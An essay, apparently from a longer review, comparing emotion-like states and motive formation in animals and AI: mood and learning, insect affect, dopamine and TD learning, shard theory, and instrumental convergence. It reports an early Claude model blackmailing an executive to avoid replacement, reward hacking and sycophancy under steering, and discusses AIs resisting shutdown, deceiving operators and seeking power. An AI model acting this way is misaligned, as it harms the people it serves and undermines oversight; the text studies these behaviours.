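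Suppose an animal expects 1 kilogram of fruit from each tree, but every tree now gives 1.5. Let γ be 2 and η be 0.5, and let the animal move its expectation a fifth of the way towards what it perceives:

| Tree | Mood on arrival | Perceived harvest (kg) | New expectation (kg) | New expectation without mood (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1.50 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Second | 0.24 | 1.78 | 1.16 | 1.10 |
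| Third | 0.36 | 1.92 | 1.18 | 1.10 |

By the third tree, the animal learns almost twice as much from one harvest as it would without a mood.

The same mechanism can do harm. If the animal stayed in this mood and kept returning to the third tree, its expectation would approach 1.92 kilograms, although the tree gives only 1.5. It would then be disappointed repeatedly, and its mood would fall. Eldar and colleagues suggest that such cycles could produce the mood swings of bipolar disorder. In depression, a low mood might make outcomes seem worse than they are, which lowers the mood further. Persistent low mood could also come from learning too slowly from bad outcomes, because expectations then stay too high.

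Moods also mislead people when they come from surprises unrelated to the decision at hand. In another experiment that Eldar and colleagues describe, people played one set of slot machines, won or lost 7 dollars on a wheel of fortune, and then played a second set. Both sets paid out about equally often. Yet among people who had reported unstable emotions, those who had won on the wheel later preferred the second set, and those who had lost preferred the first.

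Mood should therefore help an AI system only if its rewards tend to rise and fall together. A trading agent might benefit during a boom, but a coding agent that moves between unrelated projects would be in the same position as the people at the slot machines. Mood is also an approximation that takes little computation. Eldar and colleagues present it as a way to allow for general changes without working out how many there are or how large they are. A system with plenty of data and computing power could estimate them directly.

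### Learning faster by being dissatisfied

People get used to good fortune and compare what they have with what they want. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, tested whether these habits could help a simple learner. Their agents moved around a small grid in search of food, which gave a reward of 1. Empty squares gave 0. The agents learned from a modified reward:

*f* = *w*₁*r* + *w*₂(*r* − *Q*) + *w*₃(*r* − ρ)

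The first term is the actual reward. The second is habituation, because a reward counts for less as the agent comes to expect it. The third compares the reward with a fixed aspiration level, ρ. The researchers searched for the weights and aspiration level that worked best in each setting, and scored the agents only by the actual reward they collected:

| Setting | Actual reward only | Habituation only | Comparison only | Habituation and comparison |
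|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can stay at the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| The agent is sent elsewhere after eating | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| The food moves from time to time | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

Comparing rewards with an aspiration level helps because it makes the agent explore. With an aspiration level of 0.95, an empty square counts as a loss of 0.95, so the agent prefers squares it hasn't tried. Until it first finds food, an agent that learns from actual rewards alone gives every empty square a value of 0, so it wanders at random.

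Dissatisfaction also helps when the food moves. In one of Dubey and colleagues' examples, the ordinary agent's estimate of the value of the food's location climbs towards 100, because the agent counts all the future meals it expects there. Once the food has gone, the estimate takes a long time to fall. The agent with an aspiration level of 0.95 gains only 0.05 from each meal, so its estimate never exceeds 5 and it soon looks elsewhere when the food moves.

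In a larger grid, where food was harder to reach, comparison alone led some agents to avoid the food. They went back to the start after every meal, found the starting square slightly disappointing each time, and came to value it so little that they avoided the food that led back to it. One agent learned to take three steps to reach food right next to it. Adding habituation prevented this, since an agent that expects to be disappointed is pleasantly surprised when nothing happens. Aspirations that are too low also do harm, because they make an agent content with empty squares. When the options were very similar, agents that made comparisons stayed dissatisfied without doing any better.

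These results show that something like restlessness can be useful, but not that AI systems will converge on it, because Dubey and colleagues built habituation and comparison into the reward. Their learner had no model of its surroundings and no other incentive to explore, such as a bonus for novelty, so a more capable learner might benefit less from dissatisfaction. They call the modified reward "happiness" only as a simplifying assumption, so the agents' low scores on it are not evidence of suffering.

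### Anxious crayfish and pessimistic bees

If limited resources favour emotion-like states, animals very unlike us should have them too. In 2014 the neuroscientists David Anderson and Ralph Adolphs proposed criteria for recognising such states in animals that can't describe their feelings. By their criteria, an emotion state varies in intensity, is either positive or negative, and outlasts its cause. It also generalises, meaning that various causes can produce it and that it affects responses to unrelated things.

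*Agitated Honeybees Exhibit Pessimistic Cognitive Biases* (Bateson, Desire and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment that is hard to reconcile with Oatley and Johnson-Laird's view that insects had no emotion modes and only switched between fixed actions in response to simple cues. The bees first learned that one mixture of two odours came with sugar and another with bitter quinine or weaker sugar. They stuck out their tongues at the first mixture but not at the second. The researchers then shook some of the bees for 60 seconds, to imitate a predator's attack, and tested them on intermediate mixtures. *Non-mammalian models in behavioral neuroscience* reports that the shaken bees responded less to these ambiguous odours, as if they expected the worse outcome.

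The effect outlasted the shaking and changed the bees' response to something unrelated, so it meets two of the criteria. *The exploration of consciousness in insects* cites later work that tested explanations based on attention and motivation, such as shaken bees being less eager to feed, and still found an emotion-like bias the most likely one. It also describes the opposite effect, in which bees responded more positively to ambiguous cues after a surprise reward, as we would expect if mood tracks recent prediction errors.

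Pascal Fossat and colleagues reported anxiety-like behaviour in crayfish in 2014. The test uses a cross-shaped tank with two dark arms and two lit ones. *Social harassment induces anxiety-like behaviour in crayfish* describes a version in which researchers keep a crayfish under an opaque cover in the centre for a minute, then release it and film where it goes. According to *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates*, crayfish avoid the light after electric shocks or an injection of serotonin. Chlordiazepoxide, a drug that relieves anxiety in people, eliminates the effect. Harassment by other crayfish also produces this anxiety-like state.

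The drug results strengthen the resemblance to human anxiety but weaken the case for convergence. Crayfish, bees and people all use serotonin and dopamine, which suggests that they inherited these signals from a common ancestor that lived more than 500 million years ago. Bees and crayfish are both arthropods, so they may not be independent cases. If the states themselves are inherited, their long survival suggests that they are useful, but it doesn't show that a system without this ancestry would develop them.

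The chemistry doesn't match entirely, however. *Serotonin in Animal Cognition and Behavior* reports that stress raised serotonin in the brains of crayfish, whereas Bateson and colleagues found less serotonin in the blood of shaken bees. In *Acute fluoxetine exposure alters crab anxiety-like behaviour, but not aggressiveness*, untreated shore crabs spent about 200 seconds in the dark part of a tank, while those given a high dose of fluoxetine spent about 132. Fluoxetine normally makes more serotonin available, so it might have been expected to make the crabs more wary, as serotonin did in crayfish. These are different species, and the bee measurements came from blood rather than the brain, but perhaps animals inherited the signals and then evolved different uses for them. If so, the resulting states could be partly convergent. Powell and Mariscal's warning about *Anolis* lizards would still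 apply, because similar starting materials make similar results more likely.

### Emotion concepts in Claude

In language models, the rival explanation to convergence is copying, not shared ancestry. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for representations of 171 emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion, fed the stories back in and recorded its internal activity. The "vector" for an emotion was the average activity for its stories minus the average across all emotions. They also removed the main patterns of activity that occur in neutral text.

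The vectors responded to the meaning of a situation and not just to emotional words. When a user reported taking the painkiller Tylenol, the "afraid" vector grew stronger as the stated dose rose from safe to dangerous. The main direction of variation among the vectors separated pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones and correlated with people's ratings of pleasantness at 0.81. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, since even simple representations of emotion words might have a similar structure.

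To find out whether the vectors affected behaviour, the researchers *steered* the model by adding a vector to its internal activity or subtracting it. They first had Claude choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and gave each activity an Elo score, as used to rate chess players. Claude preferred activities that activated the "blissful" vector and avoided those that activated "hostile". Adding "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that Claude had chosen over another half the time would now be chosen about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" added and 15 per cent with "hostile" added.

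Anthropic's summary of the study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), reports that steering affected how often the model misbehaved. In one test, Claude played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and knew that the executive responsible was having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of these tests, though the released version rarely does. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate and adding "calm" lowered it. Moderate "anger" also increased blackmail, but strong anger made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage.

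Another test involved *reward hacking*, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. Claude had to write programs that met impossible requirements. The "desperate" vector grew stronger with each failure and subsided once a cheat had passed the tests. Steering towards "desperate" made the model cheat more, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed composed. Steering towards "calm" made it cheat less, but The Transmitter reports that activating "happy", "loving" or "calm" also made the model more sycophantic, so that it agreed with false statements.

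These experiments are good evidence that the representations influence what Claude does, but weak evidence for independent convergence, because a model has to represent anger to predict what angry people write, even if it has no urgent needs of its own. Anthropic reports that the vectors come from pretraining, and the persona selection model would explain why the Assistant then uses them. The "desperate" vector also becomes active when Claude notices it is using up its token budget, which is a real limit on the system. But people in stories get desperate when time runs out, so we would also expect this if Claude were copying human writing. After post-training, "gloomy" and "reflective" were more active and "enthusiastic" was less active, which suggests developers can change how often each emotion appears.

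The vectors also differ from the states that the functional theories describe. A mode, as Oatley and Johnson-Laird define it, lasts until the agent has dealt with the problem. Claude's vectors mostly represent whichever emotion matters for the next few words. If Claude writes a story about a grieving widow, they represent the widow's grief. Sofroniew and colleagues also trained a classifier to detect a lasting emotional state. It did well on text like its training data, but on ordinary documents it responded most to passages with little emotional content. The model may not need a lasting state, because it can look back at earlier text and work out the relevant emotion again. Transformers would then be solving the same problem in a way that brains can't.

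### What a system without human data would have to show

In a stronger test, researchers would train an agent from random weights, without human text, in a world where it has several needs and faces deadlines and unpredictable dangers. They would reward it for meeting its needs and build in nothing that resembles mood or fear. They could then look for a pattern of internal activity that various dangers trigger, that outlasts those dangers, and that changes how the agent responds to unrelated things. They could also repeat the honeybee experiment by exposing the agent to danger and then showing it an ambiguous cue.

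After finding such a pattern, researchers would still have to remove it and check whether the agent then copes worse with emergencies. The agent might hardly need the pattern, just as one network hardly needed its grid-like units for navigation. Researchers would also have to vary the constraints. If the pattern appears in several architectures but disappears when the agent has only one goal or unlimited time, limited resources probably explain it. If the pattern appears even without those constraints, limited resources don't explain it.

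### Constructed emotions and vulnerable bodies

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that the brain constructs each instance of emotion by using concepts, learned from experience and culture, to make sense of sensations from the body. On this view, emotions such as fear and anger are not separate built-in modes. The same racing heart can be part of fear before an exam and of excitement before a party. If Barrett is right, an agent raised without human culture might have interruptions and moods, but we would have no reason to expect them to fit our categories. Language models, by contrast, have learned the concepts from human text but have no bodily sensations to apply them to.

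Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio think feeling requires a body. In a 2019 article on robots, they traced feelings to *homeostasis*, the regulation that keeps a living body within the narrow range of conditions it can survive. They proposed building robots from soft, easily damaged materials so that the robots would have something of their own to protect. On this view, a token budget is a poor substitute for hunger, since running out of tokens ends a task but doesn't damage the model. In *Genes, affect, and reason*, Moss (2016) likewise treats affect as part of evolved biology, going back to the movements of single-celled organisms. Moss expects the intelligence of autonomous robots to be nothing like ours.

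This objection is stronger against claims about feeling than against the claim that an agent needs to interrupt itself and change its priorities. A delivery robot has to do both whether its casing is soft or hard. But a body may matter for function too, since a system that never eats has no use for disgust at rotten meat.

Sloman accepted part of the bodily objection in advance, granting that a machine could have the full range of human emotions, including nausea and being startled, only if it had a similar physiology or a simulation of one. But Sloman thought that a largely disembodied intelligence with the right architecture could be excited when it seemed close to a mathematical discovery and disappointed when the attempt failed. To *feel* these emotions, it would also need mechanisms for monitoring itself. Man and Damasio would require a vulnerable body instead. Experiments that shake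 bees or steer language models can't settle which view is right, because both views allow a system to have something that functions like an emotion without feeling it.

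## Do brains and AI systems acquire motives in the same way?

Animals may learn what to pursue from the prediction errors that may also drive mood. Engineers train artificial agents with nearly the same signal, so learning from reward is the strongest case for convergence in motivation.

The signal comes from *temporal-difference (TD) learning*, an algorithm that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the early 1980s. The learner keeps an estimate *V*(*s*) of the total future reward it can expect from each situation, or *state*, *s*. Later rewards count for less, by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. If the learner moves from state *s* to state *s*′ and receives a reward *r* on the way, its prediction error is

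δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*).

The first two terms are the reward it has just received plus what it now expects, and the last term is what it expected a moment ago. The learner then corrects the old estimate by a fraction α of the error:

new *V*(*s*) = old *V*(*s*) + αδ.

TD learning corrects its predictions at every step. A learner that instead waited for all its future rewards would have to remember which prediction to correct.

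### The light and the juice

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared this error with the firing of dopamine neurons in monkeys. In one task, a light came on and the monkey had to touch a lever to get a reward, such as a drop of fruit juice.

Suppose the juice is worth 1 and comes one step after the light, with γ at 0.9 and α at 0.5. The monkey can't tell when the light will come on, so the value of waiting for it stays at about 0. At first the light has no value either, so the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the value of the light rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the light itself produces an error of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the juice produces only 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Eventually the light has a value of 1:

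| | Error when the light comes on | Error if juice follows | Error if no juice follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second trial | 0.45 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| After learning | 0.9 | 0 | −1 |

The neurons behaved in much the same way. Early in training, most of them fired a burst after the reward. After several days they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the reward. If no reward came, their firing dropped below its normal rate at the moment the reward was due.

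### How independent was the match?

Schultz and colleagues note that data on how animals learn predictions originally inspired the TD learning algorithm. By the standard set at the start, this is partly borrowed design. But Sutton and Barto took the idea from animal behaviour, and they did not build in the match with single neurons that was found later. The match is therefore good evidence for a theory of animal learning, but weaker evidence that brains and engineers arrived at the same solution independently.

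A later refinement of TD learning, called distributional reinforcement learning, comes closer to independent convergence. Ordinary TD learning predicts the average reward, while the distributional version predicts the whole range of possible rewards. It uses many predictors that differ in how fast they learn from rewards above and below their predictions. Suppose a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 10. An ordinary predictor settles at 5. A predictor that learns four times as fast from rewards above its prediction settles at 8, where a gain of 2, counted four times, balances a loss of 8. A predictor that learns four times as fast from rewards below its prediction settles at 2. If a reward of 5 then arrives, it is worse than predicted for the predictor at 8 and better than predicted for the one at 2.

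AI researchers adopted distributional reinforcement learning because it worked. *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2020) reports that it can improve the performance of deep networks by a factor of two or more. The team then looked for signs of it in recordings of dopamine neurons in mice that received random amounts of liquid, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. Standard TD learning predicts that all dopamine neurons switch from negative to positive errors at the same reward size. But when the mice received 5 microlitres, 13 of 40 neurons fired significantly above their normal rate and 10 fired significantly below it. Neurons that reacted more strongly to good surprises also tended to need a larger reward before their firing rose above its normal rate, as the distributional theory predicts. *Distributional reinforcement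 learning in prefrontal cortex* reports a similar pattern in single neurons of the primate cortex.

Dabney and Kurth-Nelson (2020), in *Dopamine and temporal difference learning*, take the result as a sign that AI research is on the right track. The result is impressive because engineers had no dopamine recordings of this kind to imitate. However, the engineers reached the refinement by modifying an algorithm that came from the study of animals, and a shared starting point makes a shared next step more likely, as with the *Anolis* lizards. It is also unclear whether brains and networks benefit from the refinement for the same reason. Networks benefit partly by learning better representations, and Dabney and Kurth-Nelson only speculate that brains use it for this reason too.

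### Do dopamine neurons really signal this error?

The main challenge comes from *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022), which proposes that animals learn by looking backward from a reward to what came before it. Suppose a snack follows each of ten bell rings, and ten more snacks arrive without a bell. The bell perfectly predicts a snack, but an animal looking backward from the snacks would find that only half of them came after a bell. In this model, dopamine signals whether an event's causes are worth learning.

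Jeong and colleagues measured dopamine release in mice in eleven tests designed to separate the two theories. In the first, mice with no experience of the task received drops of sugar solution at random times. Under TD learning, the response should be largest at first, when the sugar is most unexpected, and then fall slightly. Instead, it rose in every mouse. In another test, the researchers increased the delay between a cue and its reward from 3 seconds to 9. With γ at 0.9 per second, this should reduce the cue's value from about 0.73 to 0.39. The mice learned the new delay, but their dopamine response to the cue didn't change significantly.

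These results count against the usual versions of TD learning. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out every version, because the predictions depend on how the animal divides its experience into states, which nobody can observe directly.

In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) taught mice that an odour meant a 75 per cent chance of water, and then added extra water between trials. For some mice the extra water came without warning, and for others a different odour announced it. In both groups, half of the rewards now followed the original odour, so a measure based only on what came before each reward gives the same result for both. But only the mice with unannounced water licked less in response to the original odour, and their dopamine response to it fell much further.

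TD learning can explain this if the time between trials counts as a state with its own value. The error when the odour arrives is γ*V*(odour) − *V*(waiting). Unannounced water makes waiting more valuable, so the odour is less of an improvement. Qian and colleagues had to choose the right description of the waiting period to fit the data, but recurrent networks they trained with TD learning developed a similar one by themselves. A commentary in the same journal, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), concludes that the study reaffirms the TD account.

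*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* argues that Qian and colleagues' interpretation is premature because the mice may have treated the two odours as alike. If every reward follows an odour, a general association between odours and water could protect the original association.

*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) raises a different difficulty. Mice that had 60 seconds between trials took an average of 94 trials to learn what a tone meant, whereas mice that had 600 seconds took about 9. Both groups needed about the same total time, although one had about ten times as many trials. The backward-looking model predicts this. In standard TD learning, the researcher chooses the learning rate, α, and could make it grow with the time between rewards, but the theory does not imply that it should.

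Other recordings don't settle the matter either. *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* finds that dopamine in a choice task fits prediction errors based on the animal's beliefs about which option is currently better. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* finds that the gradual rise in dopamine as a reward approaches depends on the time between trials, and argues that the backward-looking model explains this more simply. *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond* (Gershman, Assad and colleagues, 2024) argues that the original theory is probably too simple but that a modified version can answer several objections, and accepts that some findings seem to require a different explanation.

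Both sides accept that dopamine helps animals learn which events go with reward, and that its response to an event depends on past experience. That is enough for a resemblance to reinforcement learning, though a less specific one than the equation suggests. The rival model also weakens premise 3 of the argument from shared task constraints (that few solutions exist), because it is a second way to learn what leads to reward. Some AI training departs from TD learning too. One popular method for language models compares the reward for each answer with the average for several answers to the same prompt, without keeping an estimate of value.

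### The same rule with different rewards

Even if brains and AI systems both used the TD equation exactly, they could come to want different things, because the equation doesn't determine the reward, *r*. Suppose two robots with identical networks learn their way around the same house. If one is rewarded for charging its battery and the other for finding dirt, the first will come to value the cupboard with the charger and the second will come to value the kitchen floor.

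In *Two subsystems*, part of a series on brain-like AI, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that human and squirrel brains can learn very different things, even if their learning algorithms are roughly alike, because they receive different rewards. In a deliberately oversimplified example, a human brainstem might reward high social status and a squirrel's might reward burying nuts in autumn. Evolution supplied these rewards, but Schultz and colleagues point out that in engineered systems, the designers' goals determine what counts as a reward.

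A learning rule shared by brains and AI systems supports inferences from one to the other about how motives change, for example that a cue that reliably precedes reward will become attractive. To infer which motives an AI system will have, we also need to know what it is rewarded for and how rewards turn into values.

### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed *shard theory* to explain that second step. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises the theory as saying that human values are "shards", which are influences on decisions that form through rewarding events and become active in particular contexts. For example, when someone tells a joke and a friend smiles, the brain's reward system responds, and the brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to meet the friend. After many such events, the person has a lasting tendency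 to seek out and look after friends, which is active at a dinner party but mostly inactive while they fill in a tax return.

In "Reward is not the optimization target", an essay in the *Shard Theory* series (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022), Turner argues that reward shapes a learner without necessarily becoming what the learner wants. For example, a person who wants to see a friend may never have thought about dopamine.

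The argument that human development is evidence about AI has three premises:

1. The human genome specifies fairly simple rewards and a way of learning, but not values themselves.
2. Learning turns those simple rewards into complex values.
3. AI training resembles human learning closely enough for the same process to operate.

The first premise rests on a limit to what genes can specify. A gene can help build a taste receptor for sugar, but it can't pick out the neurons that will represent "my friend is happy", because each brain learns that concept from its own experience. Zador's genomic bottleneck argument supports this, since the genome is far too small to list the brain's connections.

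If the premises are true, human lives provide a great deal of relevant evidence. Billions of people have grown up with roughly similar rewards and varied experiences, and researchers could study which experiences led to which values. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, the host describes shard theory as focusing on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. *Shard Theory: An Overview* describes its aim as explaining how patterns of reward relate to learned values in both people and artificial learners.

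This claim is about how rewards lead to values, and it doesn't imply that AI systems will have human values. A shard theorist wouldn't expect a robot rewarded only for finding dirt to love its friends. But the theory gives a reason to expect AI systems to have several values that depend on context, as people do, instead of a single overriding goal.

### Byrnes's innate social drives

Byrnes partly agrees with this. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) divides the brain into a "Learning Subsystem", which includes the cortex and starts out random, and a "Steering Subsystem", which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem and contains logic that the genome specifies. The genome can't write values directly into the Learning Subsystem, so brains, like AI systems, need rewards to shape their values.

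They disagree about how much the rewards already contain. Byrnes argues as follows:

1. Similar learning algorithms produce different motives if their innate rewards differ.
2. Compassion, friendship, spite and the sense of justice depend on specific innate social drives in the Steering Subsystem.
3. AI systems will not have these drives unless developers build them in.

So an AI system that learned as people do, but from other rewards, could understand compassion well without having any. In the example of the friend's smile, Byrnes asks why a smile is rewarding in the first place. A baby might learn to like smiling faces because they come with milk, just as the monkey came to value the light because of the juice. Or the baby's brainstem might reward certain social signals even before they have been paired with milk.

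Innate circuits can be crude and still have large effects, because learning adds the detail. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* suggests that steering signals in humans direct attention to faces and voices, while in birds fed by their parents they make chicks imprint on a parent and follow it. The chick's circuit could work without a concept of "mother" by reacting to a few features that, in a nest, nearly always belong to her.

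The weakest part of Byrnes's case is that nobody can yet specify the circuits for compassion. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* gives examples of how such instincts might work, but presents them as the kind of algorithm to look for, not as accurate descriptions. Shard theory has a similar gap, because it still needs a list of simple rewards that reliably lead to friendship. If that list had to include "other people's happiness", the two positions would be hard to tell apart.

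### What would decide between them?

One test is whether a social motive fades when it no longer brings reward. If a child values a parent only because the parent brings food, then under simple TD learning the attachment should fade once other people bring the food. Attachments often last much longer than that, which seems to favour Byrnes. But learned associations can also outlast the rewards that created them. Jeong and colleagues found that the dopamine response to a cue stayed positive well after the cue had stopped predicting sugar and the mice had stopped licking in response to it. A shard theorist can add that someone who values a friend keeps arranging to meet that friend, and so maintains the value.

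Interventions on animals would be more informative. Specific innate drives would gain support if disabling a small group of cells in the hypothalamus removed parental care but left the animal able to learn everything else. The support would be stronger if no amount of suitable experience could restore the care. Shard theory would gain support if animals with intact circuits developed completely different social motives when researchers changed their early rewards. The inherited burrowing styles of deer mice show how specific innate behaviour can be, but they don't show that social motives are innate in the same way.

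Researchers could also run the experiment on artificial agents that have never seen human text. They could train one group in a shared world with rewards only for food and avoiding damage, and a second group with an additional crude reward for signs that a companion is well. They would then give each agent a chance to help a companion in a situation unlike any in training, where helping would leave the agent worse off and bring nothing in return. If the first group helped, human-like social motives would not need social rewards. If only the second group helped, Byrnes's second premise would be much more plausible, at least for learners of that kind.

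### When text comes before reward

Neither theory began with a system that reads billions of pages before it receives its first reward. Language models learn in nearly the opposite order from children:

| | Children | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| When rewards begin | At birth, while the brain is learning its first concepts | After pretraining, when the model already represents human motives |
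| Where rewards come from | Innate drives, such as hunger and perhaps social drives | Developers' tests and people's judgements of answers |
| How long rewards act | For life | Usually until developers stop training |

Whether concepts or rewards come first matters for shard theory because a newborn's rewards influence what the child attends to and therefore which concepts form. A language model's rewards can only strengthen or weaken concepts, such as kindness, vanity and revenge, that are mostly there already. Childhood is therefore a poor guide to how a language model acquires motives, even if rewards strengthen whatever led to them in both cases.

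Some evidence fits that general claim. Emergent misalignment does not develop when the user in the training examples asks for the insecure code, so it depends on the context in which the model writes the code and not just on the code. Shard theory would predict this, but the persona selection model explains it equally well.

Chatbots often act with apparent compassion even though they have no hypothalamus, which is a difficulty for Byrnes. Language models can copy compassionate behaviour from human writing, so his third premise doesn't rule it out in them. The premise remains plausible for the systems Byrnes mainly writes about, which would learn as the brain does. The chatbots' behaviour doesn't undermine his second premise either, because the people who wrote the training text had whatever innate drives people have.

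However, a copied motive has no innate drive to support it. If Byrnes is right, a person's brainstem keeps rewarding kindness for life, even in a job that pays for ruthlessness. A language model gets rewarded for kindness only if its developers arrange it. The nearest common substitute is to reward the model for users' approval, which it can also earn by flattery.

Byrnes's account gives no reason to expect a kind model to stay kind through long reinforcement learning on tasks where ruthlessness earns slightly more reward. Shard theory gives one, because learning can only strengthen what the learner actually does. Like the simulated bees that stopped visiting variable flowers, a model that never tries a ruthless answer never finds out that it earns more reward. If so, how long the kindness lasts would depend largely on how often training makes the model try answers it would normally avoid.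 Developers could test this by running the same training with more and less of this exploration and measuring how quickly the kindness disappears.

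## Does shared pressure shape final goals or only the means to them?

A robot that values finding dirt and one that guards the house both have to charge their batteries. Shared pressures may affect motives in general this way, pushing very different agents towards the same *instrumental strategies*, which they pursue as a means to something else. Their *terminal values*, which they pursue for their own sake, could still be almost anything.

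The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007) that goal-seeking systems will try to improve themselves, protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently. He thought almost all of them would also try to stop anyone changing their goals. For example, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips would probably make fewer of them if someone changed its goal to making staples.

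In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit on what it might ultimately want (the *orthogonality thesis*). He also argues that some means are useful for so many final goals that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them (the *instrumental convergence thesis*). Together, the two theses suggest that humans and AI systems will share some means but not necessarily final goals.

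Neither the instrumental convergence thesis nor the orthogonality thesis relies on human psychology. If an AI system resists being switched off because it can't finish its task otherwise, it would do so even if no human had ever feared death. The orthogonality thesis is also only about which combinations of intelligence and final goals are possible, not which goals a given kind of training is likely to produce.

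### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of instrumental convergence. A fork in a path is enough to show how the proof works. If a robot goes left, someone switches it off for good. If it goes right, it can settle in either the kitchen or the garden. Suppose the robot cares only about where it ends up, and the three outcomes are worth 1, 2 and 3 in some order:

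| Off | Kitchen | Garden | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Left |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Left |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Right |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Right |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Right |

Going right is best in four cases out of six. If a reward function makes left best, swapping its rewards for "off" and "kitchen" makes right best. Each reward function that makes left best therefore has a partner that makes right best, and the garden adds more cases where right is best. With 99 places to settle on the right instead of two, right would be best in 99 per cent of cases.

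Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over many reward functions. If the reward for each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent gets 1/2 on average when it has only one possible outcome, 2/3 when it can choose between two, and *n*/(*n* + 1) when it can choose among *n*. Going right therefore gives the robot more power, and is also the better choice for most reward functions.

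The same reasoning applies to the video game Pac-Man. Most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states are nothing like its real score. Yet for most of them, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward will avoid dying immediately, because staying alive lets it reach far more outcomes.

The theorems apply only to agents that act optimally in finite worlds they can fully observe. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to extend further, but also describe an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions. "Most" here means that every way of shuffling the rewards counts equally, whereas developers choose rewards for a purpose.

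The count also depends on which outcomes we treat as different. If the robot could choose to be off in the hall, the cellar or the attic, and its rewards could differ between them, left would be best in three cases out of five. Currie's grain problem therefore applies to outcomes as well as traits.

### Which plan will the system choose?

Some AI safety writers make the stronger claim that instrumental convergence is a fact about the set of possible plans and has nothing to do with AI psychology. In 2023 Rob Bensinger asked readers to imagine picking a random plan, weighted by length, from all the plans that would achieve something as hard as running a human brain on a fast computer. Bensinger thought carrying out that plan would very probably kill everyone.

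Turner disputed the stronger claim in January 2026. A plan has no effect until something selects it, and Turner counts whatever affects the selection as psychology, including goals, habits and methods of search. Suppose that an AI system has two plans for finding a new drug. One involves deceiving its operators to get more computers and has a 95 per cent chance of success. The other is honest and has an 80 per cent chance. The world determines these chances, and so determines that the honest plan is 15 percentage points less likely to succeed. Whether the system accepts the lower chance depends on how it chooses. It will deceive its operators if it picks the plan most likely to succeed, but not if it first rules out deception.

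One reply compares counting plans to counting the possible arrangements of gas particles. If an open door connects two containers, nobody can expect to close it with nearly all the gas on the left, because so few arrangements put it there. A device that tracked every particle could do this in principle, but counting arrangements still explains why an ordinary person will fail. Counting plans might be a similarly good first guess about AI. The person who made this comparison left open whether it holds. Turner accepts that someone could reasonably propose the weaker claim that optimising hard for success will by default produce systems that select dangerous plans, largely because such plans are so common. Another reader objected mainly to the word "psychology", which makes people think of human minds.

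The comparison works for gases because their particles move through the possible arrangements without favouring orderly ones. Language models are pretrained on human text and then rewarded for particular answers, which is a very different way of sampling plans. Counting plans is therefore a poor guide to language models, though it might be a better guide to a system that learned from scratch with rewards only for success.

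### Why limited agents may need other rewards

So far the agents have known which means serve their ends. An agent that can't work this out may do better if it wants the means directly. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, tested this by separating *fitness*, the standard by which one judges an agent's whole life, from the rewards that the agent learns from. They define the best reward function as

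*r*\* = the *r* that maximises E[*F*(*h*)],

where *h* is the history of an agent that learns from *r*, *F*(*h*) is the fitness of that history, and E is the average over a range of environments.

In their first experiment, a simulated animal lived for 75,000 steps on a 6-by-6 grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Eating relieved its hunger for one step and added 1 to its fitness. Drinking added nothing, but the animal couldn't eat while thirsty. After a drink, its thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The corners that held food and water changed from one life to the next. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, and this one produced the highest fitness:

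| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The animal was hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. In that row, thirst is slightly unpleasant in itself, although it has no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that beat the best one based only on fitness included a penalty for thirst. The size of the penalty also mattered, because animals that got too much reward for quenching their thirst didn't eat often enough.

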